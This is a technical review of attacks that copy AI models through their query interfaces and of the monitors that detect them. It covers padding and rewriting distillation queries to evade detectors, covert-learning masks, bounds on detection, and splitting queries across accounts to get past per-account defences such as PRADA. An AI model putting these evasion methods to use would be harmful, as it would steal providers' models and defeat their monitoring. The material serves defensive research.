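Whether the padding was worth the extra queries depended on the detector. Khilar spread each campaign over 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and held out 17 weeks of traffic for a final test. Two of the three main detectors caught no padded campaigns in those weeks. The third, which looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction, caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup.

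That third detector typically raised its first alarm in the first week, with or without padding. By then the student had gained an estimated 8.8 points from a maths-only campaign and 5.6 from a padded one, so padding reduced the gain by about three points without delaying the typical first alarm beyond the first week. However, the alarm rule behind these figures was loose, and it also raised an alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs that contained no attack.

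### Campaigns that escaped the detectors

To make a campaign harder to detect, Khilar used only real users' prompts, half about maths and half about other things. The three main detectors flagged it in at most 4% of weeks, close to their false-alarm rate of about 2%, but a simpler scan of topic volumes flagged it in 10%. The student gained 2.2 points from 3,000 queries, 79% less than the 10.4 points it gained from the maths dataset.

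Sending more queries did not help. Sending 10,000 gained only 1.5 points, because the attacker had just 2,933 maths prompts and had to reuse them. Many of those prompts may also have been the wrong kind of maths for GSM8K. But when Khilar kept only the 972 that most resembled the benchmark's questions, 3,000 queries built from them gained 1.1 points.

Khilar then tried to increase the supply by having a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of real users. A classifier scored a rewrite as more artificial than a real prompt about 98% of the time, and 97% of the time after the model had twice redone the rewrites that were caught. Only 395 passed as real. Khilar resampled the rewrites to match real users' maths prompts as closely as the classifier could measure, which left the equivalent of 151 distinct rewrites. The resulting campaign escaped every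 detector and gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from the maths dataset.

In another version, each account copied a real user's week of activity but replaced that user's maths questions with rewrites. This version gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries and escaped every detector that examined the queries themselves, but a monitor that tracked the share of accounts asking mostly about maths caught it in 58% of weeks.

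The 42% is the best of a few attempts and is weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could keep. All of these campaigns were short of prompts that were both useful and ordinary-looking, and a stronger model might write many more. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from two training runs scored on 400 problems. The untrained student solved 14 of these, and the hidden campaigns added between 4 and 18. For a score of about 8%, the standard error on 400 problems is roughly 1.4 points, about a third of a 4.4-point gain.

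These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one small student model on one benchmark. The answers came from datasets and chat logs rather than a live victim model. A live model might explain its working better or worse than the recorded answers, which would change how much the student learns from each useful query.

### When the student already has the skill

Hiding the maths prompts among natural ones did not measurably reduce the gains of a different student, Qwen2.5-0.5B. This model has about 500 million parameters and could already solve about 34% of the GSM8K problems. Training it on 100 maths prompts raised its score by 9.8 points, and training it on 900 raised it by 8.6. When natural prompts replaced half of the maths prompts, the gains were 9.8 and 10.1 points, respectively.

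Khilar calls this "elicitation", where training brings out an ability the student already has, and uses "extraction" for teaching it one it lacks. Qwen could already do much of the maths and mainly had to learn how to present its answers, for which fifty examples were enough. SmolLM2 had to learn the maths itself and was still improving at 10,000 queries.

If G(n) is the gain from *n* useful queries, an attacker who replaces half of them with useless cover queries loses G(n) − G(n/2). This loss is close to zero once the learning curve is flat, but substantial while the curve is still rising. It therefore depends on how much the student can still learn, which a provider can't see from the queries.

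An attacker who only needs to bring out a skill the student model already has can also send very few queries. In Khilar's simulations, an ordinary-looking account sent about 33 queries a week, so three accounts could collect about 100 examples in a week. This was the most query-efficient copying in these experiments and probably the hardest to detect. It also took the least from the victim, since a student that needs only a hundred worked examples could learn from a public dataset, as this one did.

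A company that trains a large model on a rival's answers probably wants to improve some skills its model already has in part and add others that it lacks. Khilar's results suggest that hiding the queries would hinder only the learning of skills the model lacks. But the only student that hiding hindered was also the smallest. A larger one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 12.0 points on a harder maths benchmark from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000, so it too seems to have had the skill already. Khilar did not test a large student on a skill it lacked, which is the case that matters most to a provider whose rivals train large models.

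## How query count and visibility add up to evidence

Each query from an attacker adds a little evidence, and the detector raises an alarm when the total is high enough. An attacker can keep the total low by sending fewer queries or by making each one less unusual. Active selection reduces the number of queries but may make each one more unusual. Statisticians can measure both effects in the same unit and calculate which is larger.

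### Measuring the evidence in a query

Suppose 10% of customers' queries to a model are about chemistry, compared with 20% of an attacker's. An attacker's query is then twice as likely as a customer's to be about chemistry, and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 times as likely to be about something else. To combine independent queries, the provider multiplies these ratios or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. Each chemistry query adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the total, and each other query subtracts 0.118. Each query from an attacker therefore adds an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044.

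This average is the relative entropy of the attacker's queries with respect to the customers', also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In general,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

where Q(x) is the probability that the attacker sends query x and P(x) is the probability that a customer does. The unit is the nat. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If *d* is the relative entropy per query, *n* independent queries give *n* · *d* nats on average.

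*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced tests that keep a running total of this kind. In the one-sided version, the provider raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate. For α = 1%, the threshold is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, where an attacker would be 100 times as likely as a customer to send those queries. For a customer, the product of the ratios averages 1 no matter how many queries they send, so it reaches 100 for at most 1% of customers over their whole history, not just in one week.

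An attacker's total rises by *d* per query on average, so the alarm comes after about

ln(1/α)/d

queries. For the chemistry example, that is 4.6/0.044, or about 104 queries.

### Why no test is faster

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this number is also a lower limit. Any test that eventually catches every attacker and wrongly flags at most a share α of customers needs at least this many queries on average.

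If each query gives the provider *d* nats of evidence and the alarm takes *n* queries on average, the provider has collected an average of *n* · *d* nats by the time of the alarm. Knowing only whether the alarm was triggered can't provide more evidence than the full record. The attacker always triggers the alarm eventually, and a customer does so with probability at most α, so this yes or no alone provides at least ln(1/α) nats. Therefore *n* · *d* must be at least ln(1/α).

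*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that the first step holds exactly even when an observer uses earlier results to decide what to look at next. A provider that inspects suspicious accounts more closely may find stronger evidence in them, but it still needs the same total amount of evidence.

A provider that accepts some missed attacks needs less evidence. If it may miss a share β of them, Wald's approximation for the average number of queries is

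[(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α))] / d.

With α = 1%, the required total is 4.6 nats if the detector misses no attacks, 3.8 if it misses one in ten, and 1.6 if it misses half.

### Three invented attacks

The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns give the average number of queries before the alarm and the share of the attack they represent.

| Attack | Queries planned | Nats per query | Total nats | Alarm at α = 1% | Alarm at α = 1 in 10 million |
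|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 230 (23%) | 806 (81%) |
| B | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 4,605 (46%) | 16,118 (after the attack ends) |
| C | 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 4,605 (4.6%) | 16,118 (16%) |

Attacker A needs a tenth as many queries as attacker B, but each one provides 20 times as much evidence, so the alarm comes after a smaller share of the attack. If each of A's queries provided only 0.005 nats, the alarm would come at about query 921, with 92% of the attack complete. Active selection therefore helps the attacker finish undetected if it reduces the number of queries by a larger factor than it increases the evidence per query.

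Attacker C is the slowest and gets the smallest share of the work done. Its queries are exactly as unusual as B's, so it triggers the alarm after the same number of queries, when it has barely started. Slowness protects an attacker only if each query deviates less from benign traffic.

The last column matters for a provider with many customers. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100,000 accounts at about 1%, the provider must set α at one in ten million, which raises the required total from 4.6 to 16.1 nats. B would then usually finish before being detected.

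The alarm can also come much earlier or later than average. When each query deviates only slightly, the standard deviation of the number of queries before the alarm is about √(2 ln(1/α))/d, or roughly 150 queries for A and 3,000 for B at α = 1%. Modeling the running total as a random walk gives B about a 6% chance of finishing before the alarm and A about 0.2%. Stopping A at 23% of its queries can still leave it with more than 23% of the benefit, since a substitute model often learns most from the first queries.

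### Evidence in the pattern

If queries depend on one another, the provider has to measure the evidence in each query given the earlier ones. Bisection on the threshold model is an extreme case, because after the first few queries the spacing is hard to explain by chance. A customer who sends random numbers would fit the bisection pattern for the first six queries with probability below 0.4%, so at α = 1% the alarm comes by the sixth query. At that point the attacker has narrowed the threshold only to an interval 1/64 wide. All ten queries together provide at least 18 nats of evidence, or an average of at least 1.8 per query.

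The random attacker on the same model sends 2,047 queries, and only their number is evidence, because these customers also query at random. Here the efficient attack is far easier to detect by its pattern. But suppose that one customer in 50 also bisects, like the loan applicant who tries different incomes. An attacker is then at most 50 times as likely as a customer to produce the bisecting pattern. The total evidence is therefore at most ln 50 = 3.9 nats, which is below the 4.6 needed for an alarm.

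### Queries that carry no evidence

If an attacker's queries follow exactly the same distribution as customers' queries, *d* = 0. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the total doesn't change, and only the volume of queries can reveal the attacker. If one customer in 200 sends as many queries in a week as the attacker does, the volume provides ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats of evidence. The attacker can reduce this evidence by spreading the queries over more accounts.

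The match has to cover the whole stream of queries, including their order and how one follows from another. Random queries from an unsuitable source, such as Wikipedia for a film-review classifier, don't match in this way, however slowly the attacker sends them.

### The least detectable way to ask for more

Most customers' queries are of little use to an attacker who wants one particular skill. Khilar asks how an attacker can raise the share of useful queries while adding as little evidence as possible. Let *p* be the share of benign traffic that is useful and *c* the larger share that the attacker wants. The best method is to draw the useful queries exactly as customers' useful queries are distributed, draw the rest exactly as customers' other queries are distributed, and change only the proportions. The evidence per query is then

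d(c|p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

Any other method with the same proportions adds evidence, because the queries within one or both groups would also differ from customers'.

In the chat log that Khilar used, 1.48% of benign queries fell in the maths region. The table applies the formula to that share, with α = 1%. The final column gives the average number of useful queries the attacker sends before an alarm.

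| Share of useful queries | Nats per query | Queries before the alarm | Useful queries among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00084 | 5,500 | 110 |
| 3% | 0.0061 | 750 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 4.2 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the share of useful queries from its natural level adds very little evidence of an attack per query, while raising it to half adds over 200 times as much. An attacker who stays closer to the natural share needs more queries for each useful one, but collects more useful ones before triggering the alarm. This slower approach works here, unlike in attack C, because each query deviates less.

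The same formula applies to selection from a pool of natural data. If an attacker draws only from the most informative tenth of customers' queries, the provider gains ln 10 = 2.3 nats of evidence per query, even though a customer might have sent any one of them. If the attacker draws from the more informative half, the provider gains 0.69 nats per query. These figures assume that the provider can tell which queries belong to the selected part. If the attacker selects by the substitute model's uncertainty, the provider can't observe that uncertainty directly and will usually get less evidence.

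### The square-root law

When *c* is close to *p*, the formula simplifies to

d(c|p) ≈ (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)).

Over *n* queries, the attacker sends m = n(c − p) more useful queries than customers would. Keeping the total evidence below ln(1/α) requires

m²/(2p(1 − p)n) < ln(1/α),

and therefore

m < √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 over twelve weeks. With *p* = 1.48%, customers sending the same number of queries would include about 291 useful ones. At α = 1%, the attacker's limit is about 51 more than that, for a total of about 342. Doubling the extra 51 takes four times as many queries, or 48 weeks at the same rate.

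The square root comes from random variation in benign traffic. The number of useful queries among 19,680 benign ones varies with a standard deviation of about 17, and the attacker hides the extra useful queries in that variation. The variation grows with the square root of the number of queries, while the expected number of useful queries grows in direct proportion to it, so the percentage gain from selection shrinks over time. At the limit, selection gives the attacker 61% more useful queries than choosing at random from the same traffic over one week, 18% more over twelve weeks, and 8% more over a year.

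Sending all 51 queries is unsafe for the attacker because it adds about three standard deviations to the expected count. A provider that counted useful queries at the end of the twelve weeks, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would detect the attack about three times in four. To keep the detection rate to 5%, the attacker could add only about 12 queries.

The same law appears in research on hidden messages. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes a sender who hides a message in the noise of a channel that someone else is watching. The longest message the sender can hide grows with the square root of the number of times they use the channel. Steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary files, has the same limit. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), the sender can hide less if they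 don't know a minimum level for the noise at the watcher's end.

An extraction attacker similarly has to know what customers send. An attacker who believed that 2% of benign queries were useful, when the real share was 1.48%, would make 2% of their own queries useful and expect to leave no evidence. A provider that knew the real share would raise the alarm after about 5,500 queries on average, in the fourth week.

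### When the provider knows less

These calculations assume that queries are independent, that the provider knows both distributions, and that it knows which accounts to watch. Khilar's tests suggest that these assumptions matter a lot. The three main detectors hardly ever flagged the campaign of real users' prompts, half of them about maths, even though by the formula it carried about 2,330 nats of evidence a week, some 500 times the amount needed for an alarm at α = 1%.

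Some evidence was visible but too weak to cross the threshold. The detector that looks for accounts shifting in the same direction scored this campaign above a benign window 97% of the time. But random real prompts also scored above benign windows 88% of the time, so part of the difference came from how Khilar assembled the simulated accounts.

Queries are not independent, because a person who asks one maths question often asks another. Ten questions from one homework sheet are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated maths questions. Agrawal and colleagues prove their limit only for independent observations from a fixed distribution. Khilar notes that the formula for the least detectable campaign can be extended to sessions in which each query depends on the one before, but the figure of 51 doesn't include this correction.

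The provider also has no single distribution for benign traffic, because customers differ. If any of several distributions could be benign, the one closest to the attacker's limits how quickly the provider can detect the attack, as Agrawal and colleagues show. Suppose some customers send 30% maths queries. An attacker who sends 50% differs from them by only 0.087 nats per query instead of 1.42, and the average alarm comes after 53 queries instead of three. A provider that ignored these customers could raise the alarm sooner, but it would also flag those customers.

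Providers usually don't know the attacker's distribution either. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) describes a sequential test that compares two streams when neither distribution is known in advance. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, the same measure as Liu and colleagues' detector. Halving the discrepancy roughly quadruples the number of observations the test needs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and for some pairs of distributions no test can do much better.

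A provider that learns what is normal from past traffic is also limited in how much evidence it can gain from a single week. Khilar describes a version of the sequential test that compares each week's score with scores from past benign windows. With 320 past windows, a week adds at most 2.24 nats, even if its score far exceeds all 320. An alarm at α = 1% therefore takes at least three weeks.

This cap favours efficient attackers, because the test cannot catch anyone who finishes within two weeks. With this test, one detector in Khilar's simulations typically caught the undisguised maths campaign in the third week, compared with the first week under a simple weekly threshold. The delay let the student model gain an estimated 12.7 points instead of 8.8. In return, the sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

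Finally, the provider has to know which queries to add together. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that PRADA and similar defences assume they can link queries to identifiable users, such as by account or internet address, and that these users hardly collaborate. In Khilar's chat log, about 0.25% of weekly account records belonged to users who came for maths. If an attacker's account exactly copies one of these users, its queries provide at most ln 400 ≈ 6 nats of evidence, however many it sends.

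A provider that can't tell which of these accounts belong to the attacker can only notice that there are more of them than usual. Among 100,000 accounts, about 250 would be maths users in a typical week, with a standard deviation of about 16 if they were independent. By the same square-root reasoning, Khilar calculates that an attacker could add about 14 such accounts for twelve weeks before reaching the limit at α = 1%. At 33 queries per account per week, the attacker could send over 5,500 queries, many of them useful, whereas a provider that knows which accounts to watch would limit the attacker to 51 extra useful queries. If ordinary users' activity is correlated, as when students have the same homework, the attacker's accounts would be even harder to notice.

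### Limits on detecting similar queries

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) study a narrower kind of detector, which flags queries that are too similar to earlier ones. They focus on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker who can't see inside the model often sends many slightly altered copies of one image to learn which changes affect the answer.

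The detector converts each image into a list of features and measures distances between the lists. Hooda and colleagues prove that its detection rate is at most

Pr[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − f)]

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the random alteration, M is the average distance between two natural images, and f is the chance that two natural images count as too similar. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the conversion to features stretches distances. Larger alterations lower this limit, as does a stricter limit on false alarms.

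The bound is loose because K_U/K_L is at least 1, which keeps the bound close to 100% until the alterations are about as large as the distance between two unrelated images. If 784-pixel images lie 10 apart on average, noise that large would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would obscure the picture.

Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on up to a million natural images from each of two collections, and on 100 images altered with noise of different strengths. Detecting more attacks always meant more false alarms. Stronger noise made an attacker's queries less alike, so reaching the same detection rate meant more false alarms, but it also gave the attacker a worse estimate of how to change the image.

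Hooda and colleagues suggest that similar queries also explain why SEAT, which detects similar pairs, can force an extraction attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. But they didn't test any extraction attacks, and the trade-off may not carry over to them. An attacker looking for the best change to one image has to query close to that image, while an attacker copying a model needs answers from all over the input space. Spreading out extraction queries can make them both harder to detect and more informative, as T-RND's larger steps did on traffic signs.

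## Queries that provably look random

Some models are so hard to copy from random queries that an attacker has to choose queries carefully, and the chosen queries can usually be told apart from random ones. Suppose a model takes 1,000 binary features and depends on two hidden groups of ten. It answers yes if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first group contains an odd number of ones, or most of the second group are ones. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes models of this kind as seemingly beyond every known method of learning from random examples. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible first groups, and guessing nine of the ten features correctly does not help predict the answers.

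Chosen queries make the first group easy to find. The attacker sends one random input and then 1,000 copies of it, each with a different bit flipped. Flipping a feature in the first group always changes the answer. Flipping one in the second group changes it only when the vote is close, so the attacker can tell the two groups apart by repeating the test with a few more starting inputs. But two random inputs of this length would differ in about 500 bits rather than one, so a detector that looks for similar queries would catch the attack almost immediately.

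Canetti and Karchmer looked for a way to get the benefit of such queries while sending only strings that look random. They call this covert learning.

### What the observer may learn

Their main example is a biologist who wants results that only she can use, even though everyone in the lab can watch her experiments. They also apply the idea to model extraction, where the learner is the attacker and the observer is the provider's monitor. The learner composes each query from scratch, as in the attacks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues study.

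A covert learner must end up with a good copy of the model while keeping the record of its queries and answers private. The record is private if an efficient program, called a simulator, can produce fake records that no efficient program can tell from real ones. The simulator gets some random inputs with the model's answers to them, but it can't choose any queries. Any method an observer uses to learn something from the real record would also work on a fake one, so the observer could have learned the same thing from random examples alone. The simulator also doesn't know what kind of model the learner is looking for, so the record doesn't reveal that either.

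"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

The observer sees the answers, so the definition can't guarantee that the observer learns nothing. It is therefore useful only for models that are hard to learn from random examples. For other models, the learner can send random queries, which are private by definition. For example, an attacker who can copy a house-number model by sending random house numbers has no chosen queries to hide.

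### Masking a query

Canetti and Karchmer first show how this works for parity functions. A parity function has a hidden set of bits that count, and its answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If *k* is a string with a 1 at each position that counts, the answer to an input *x* is

⟨k, x⟩ = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ,

where 1 + 1 = 0.

Anyone can find *k* from slightly more than *n* random examples by solving linear equations. But if some of the answers are wrong, the equations contradict one another, and nobody knows an efficient way to find *k*. The Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient way exists. One form of the assumption is that no efficient program can tell (A, As ⊕ e) from (A, r), where A is a random table of bits, *s* is a secret string, *e* is a string with a few 1s in random positions, *r* is a completely random string, and ⊕ adds strings bit by bit.

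The simplest way to find out whether a particular bit counts is to send a string with a 1 only at that position. No random source would produce such a string, so the learner masks it:

1. The learner sends *n* random queries and records the answers.
2. The learner secretly picks a few of those queries and adds them together bit by bit.
3. The learner secretly flips a few bits of the sum. The result is the mask.
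4. The learner adds the query they really want to ask to the mask, and sends the total.
5. The learner takes the answer and adds the recorded answers to the queries picked in step 2.

Suppose the inputs have four bits, the second and third count, and the learner wants to know whether the third does. The direct query would be 0010. The provider sees these five queries instead:

| Query | Input | Answer |
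|---|---|---|
| Random | 1011 | 1 |
| Random | 0110 | 0 |
| Random | 1101 | 1 |
| Random | 0011 | 1 |
| Masked | 0101 | 1 |

The learner secretly picked the first and third queries, which add up to 0110, and flipped the last bit to get the mask 0111. Adding 0010 gave the query 0101. The answer was 1, and adding the two recorded answers gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the third bit counts.

This works because a parity function's answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of its answers to the individual inputs. Adding the recorded answers removes the picked queries' contribution, which leaves the answer to 0010 plus any effect of the flipped bit. The fourth bit doesn't count, so flipping it didn't change the answer. If the learner had flipped the second bit instead, the masked query would have been 0000, with answer 0, and the learner would have wrongly concluded that the third bit doesn't count.

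With four bits, the provider could try all 16 ways of picking earlier queries and notice that one of them nearly reproduces the fifth. With thousands of bits, there are far too many to try, and the secret flips prevent the provider from solving linear equations instead. Distinguishing the masks from random strings would require breaking the LPN assumption.

The answers reveal nothing either, because the victim model in this construction gives a few wrong answers at random, which makes finding *k* from them an LPN problem too. The simulator can output random strings as queries and coin tosses as answers. The order of the queries isn't informative, since the learner can send them all in one batch.

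### Evidence that the provider can't compute

Masked queries look random only to an observer with limited computing power. In Canetti and Karchmer's construction, the learner picks each earlier query with probability 1/√n and flips each bit with the same probability. For 10,000-bit queries, the learner makes about 100 picks and 100 flips per masked query. These choices contain about 1,600 bits of randomness, compared with 10,000 in a random string. Each masked query therefore gives an observer with unlimited computing power at least 5,800 nats of evidence, measured by relative entropy, which is over a thousand times the 4.6 nats needed for an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate.

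A provider with unlimited computing power would detect the learner at the first masked query, but real providers have no known way to do this. Relative entropy measures how quickly the best possible test could detect an attack, but that test may require more computing power than any provider has.

### What masking costs

Masking makes each decoded answer very unreliable. If about 100 of 10,000 bits count, the 100 flips hit about one of those bits on average, and about one of the 100 recorded answers is also wrong. The decoded answer is wrong when the total number of these errors is odd, so it is right only about 50.9% of the time. Canetti and Karchmer's proof needs only a rate above 50.1%, because the learner can repeat the procedure with new masks and take a majority vote.

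By this estimate, finding all 10,000 bits with 99% confidence takes over 70,000 repeats. Each repeat uses 10,000 random queries and up to 10,000 masked ones, for a total of roughly 1.5 billion queries. A learner that hides nothing could send each direct query seven times and take a majority vote, using 70,000 queries in total. Hiding therefore multiplies the number of queries by about 20,000.

The same technique works for decision trees, but it is even less efficient. Decision trees are a more realistic target than parity functions. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) calls them the prime example of an interpretable model. When the inputs are made of bits, a weighted sum of parity functions, each involving only a few bits, can closely approximate a small tree. A learner that does not hide its queries can find these parity functions with the Goldreich–Levin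 algorithm, which compares answers to pairs of queries that differ in one bit. Canetti and Karchmer mask each query separately, so the two queries in a pair no longer look alike.

Because a decision tree isn't a parity function, its answer to a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its answers to each input, so the learner can't decode individual answers. The answers are still weakly correlated with the parity functions the learner is looking for. If an open learner would see a correlation of size τ, masking reduces it to about τ/n^2.4. The number of queries needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse square of its size, so the covert learner needs about n^4.8 times as many queries as the open learner.

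| Number of features | Covert queries for each open query |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 2 million |
| 100 | About 4.6 billion |

If an open learner could copy a tree with 100 features using 1,000 queries, copying it covertly would cost about $460 million at Amazon's 2016 price per prediction. This estimate ignores constant factors. It also comes from a proof meant to show only that the number of queries grows as a fixed power of *n*, so a better covert learner might need far fewer.

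The proof for decision trees needs a stronger assumption, subexponential LPN, under which LPN stays hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat more than 2^√n steps. Under this assumption, the copy's error on random inputs is at most four times that of the best small tree, plus a margin the learner chooses. If the victim model is itself a small tree, the best tree makes no errors, so the copy's error is at most the margin.

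### Why no efficient defence can be both complete and sound

In 2023, Karchmer used covert learning to prove a theorem about observational defences, which are programs that read a client's queries and decide whether to keep answering. A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops any client who would otherwise copy the model.

There is a simple argument that a defence could provably protect a model by forcing every client's queries to look like random draws. An attacker would then get only random examples, so any efficient method of copying the model would also be an efficient way to learn it from random examples. If the model is hard to learn that way, no such method exists.

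For example, a provider could draw every input itself and publish the answers. The attacker could then do no better than someone learning from random examples, but customers couldn't ask about their own cases, so the defence would not be complete.

The argument has a gap when clients choose their own inputs. It assumes the attacker knows only the queries and answers, but a covert learner also knows the masks that make its queries look random to the provider, and can use them to extract information from answers that would otherwise seem useless.

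Karchmer's theorem applies to decision trees of polynomial size, meaning that the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. For these models, no efficient defence with a basic form of completeness can be sound unless the subexponential LPN assumption is false. Suppose some benign clients send random inputs, and the defence wrongly stops at most 1% of those clients. If it stopped covert learners noticeably more often, anyone could use it to tell masked queries from random ones, which the assumption rules out. The defence must therefore let about 99% of covert learners through, and they nearly always end up with a good copy of the model, without needing to know how the defence works.

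Khilar proves a related limit without any cryptographic assumption, for the case where benign behaviour exactly matches the attack. If a group of ordinary users behaves just like the attackers in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can detect the attack at most α/π of the time. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detection rate can't exceed 10%. Khilar's limit holds however much computing power the provider has, while Karchmer's result allows attack queries to differ greatly from benign ones, as long as the difference is too hard to compute.

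If the assumption holds, not every efficient way of choosing queries can be detected. But "efficient" is used in its technical sense, which still includes an attack that needs billions of times as many queries as one that doesn't try to hide. The theorem doesn't show that an undetectable attack can also save queries in the ordinary sense.

A provider might try to get around the theorem by giving false answers instead of blocking clients. Canetti and Karchmer therefore also consider this case, assuming that the learner already has some random inputs with their true answers. In each round, the learner randomly either sends masked queries or checks the provider with these known inputs, and the provider can't tell which. If half of the rounds are checks, a provider that falsified the answers in ten rounds would have about one chance in a thousand of avoiding every check. The checks expose selective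 lying, but the learner can't recover the truth from a provider that always lies.

### Where the theorem stops

The covert learner hides the pattern of its queries but not their number. In the formal definition, even the simulator receives that number. The theorem therefore applies to a defence that lets benign clients send as many random queries as the attack needs. A provider whose customers never send a billion queries can set a limit below that without inconveniencing them.

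Real customers also don't send random strings of bits. A loan application made of random bits might combine values that no real applicant would have, such as an age of three and four mortgages. A provider could reject such applications without affecting its customers, just as VarDetect can flag images of random noise without flagging ordinary ones. The attacker would then need masks that turn any chosen query into a realistic application. Adding random strings doesn't do this, and Khilar's attempts to disguise maths questions as real users' prompts show how difficult it can be.

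The copy's accuracy is also guaranteed only on uniformly random inputs. A copy that makes few errors on those could still be wrong about many real applicants, who make up a tiny part of all possible strings.

Neither Karchmer's theorem nor the construction behind it covers neural networks. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, reports little progress on new algorithms for the 2021 version of covert learning and suggests that its strict requirements may be the reason.

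### When chosen queries don't help

Some models are hard to copy even with chosen queries, so a provider would not need a detector to protect them. Angluin and Kharitonov proved this for several classes of model in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), under cryptographic assumptions such as that certain large numbers are hard to factor.

The proof treats the decryption function of an encryption system as the victim model, which takes an encrypted message and outputs 1 if the message decrypts to 1. An attacker can use the public key to create any number of encrypted messages with known answers, and can also query the model on any string. If the system is secure, the attacker still can't predict the model's output on a new encrypted message noticeably better than by guessing. Any class of models that can express decryption for such a system must therefore contain some models that nobody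 can copy efficiently.

These classes include logical formulas and circuits with a fixed number of layers whose units output 1 when enough of their inputs are on. Such circuits are a simple kind of neural network, so if the assumptions hold, some neural networks cannot be copied efficiently. This does not guarantee that the networks companies train are hard to copy, because the hard cases are built around encryption, and attackers have copied trained image classifiers with tens of thousands of queries.

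Angluin and Kharitonov also consider formulas that list alternative sets of conditions, such as "employed and over 30, or owns a house". If certain standard cryptographic functions exist, then either attackers can learn these formulas without chosen queries, or chosen queries don't make learning them feasible. The proof relies on digital signatures. Roughly, the model can answer no to any input without a valid signature. An attacker who can't forge signatures then gets a no for every input they compose and learns nothing from those answers.

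This result allows customers' inputs to follow any distribution, including one where every input carries a signature. Canetti and Karchmer's results concern uniformly random inputs, for which chosen queries can help a great deal. How much an attacker gains from choosing queries therefore depends on the inputs the copy must handle and on the type of model.

### Hiding without cryptographic assumptions

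Canetti and Karchmer also describe a covert learner that needs no cryptographic assumption. It works for models that depend on only a few of their input bits, and it must start with some random examples that the observer hasn't seen. The learner flips one randomly chosen bit of each example and sends only the altered version. If the model's answer differs from the answer for the original example, that bit matters. The open attack on the 1,000-bit model was detectable because its queries were similar to each other. Here the observer sees only the altered half of each pair, and a random string with one bit flipped is still random, so no amount of computing power would help the observer tell these queries from random ones.

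Anand and colleagues also combine a public source of data with a private one. In one of their simpler examples, the learner wants to find a parity function whose answers are always correct. Suppose the function takes 100 bits and the learner publicly collects 90 random examples, none of which follows from the others. This leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. The learner then finds the right one using private queries that return averages over many inputs. An observer can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

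Most of their results concern quantum data, where observing a message can disturb it and so reveal the observer. Even with quantum data, they prove that some kinds cannot be collected covertly if the observer has unlimited powers. Their protocols for those kinds therefore assume a weaker observer, such as one with no quantum memory. They leave the consequences for model extraction open. An attacker would need a private source of information about the victim model, which few are likely to have.

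Locally covert learning, a variant from 2023, replaces the private source with several public ones. Anand and colleagues describe a learner who queries two or more copies of the model and has to hide from anyone who watches all but one of them. This also works without a cryptographic assumption. For example, to query a parity function on *q* in secret, the learner sends a random string *r* to one copy and *r* ⊕ *q* to the other, then adds the two answers. Each copy receives a perfectly random string, and the learner sends two queries for each one they want answered, instead of thousands or billions.

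A provider that runs both copies can compare their logs and find pairs of queries whose sum is suspiciously simple. But if the provider examines each account separately, as PRADA does, two accounts would hide the learner as well as two copies of the model would.

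## Spreading an extraction over many accounts

PRADA needs more than 100 distances from an account before it can raise an alarm. An attacker who sends 1,600 queries from one account soon exceeds that number, but splitting them among 50 accounts leaves only 32 queries per account, too few for PRADA to test. Other detectors that keep a separate record for each account have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues' detector avoids it by examining windows of mixed traffic, but its alarms don't indicate which accounts to block.

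### What remains in each account

Splitting a stream also separates related queries. A set of 1,600 queries contains about 1.28 million pairs. If the attacker assigns the queries to 50 accounts at random, only 24,800 of those pairs, or 2%, stay within one account. A Papernot image and the image it was made from would end up in different accounts 98% of the time. In bisection, ten accounts could send one query each, and no account would contain a detectable pattern.

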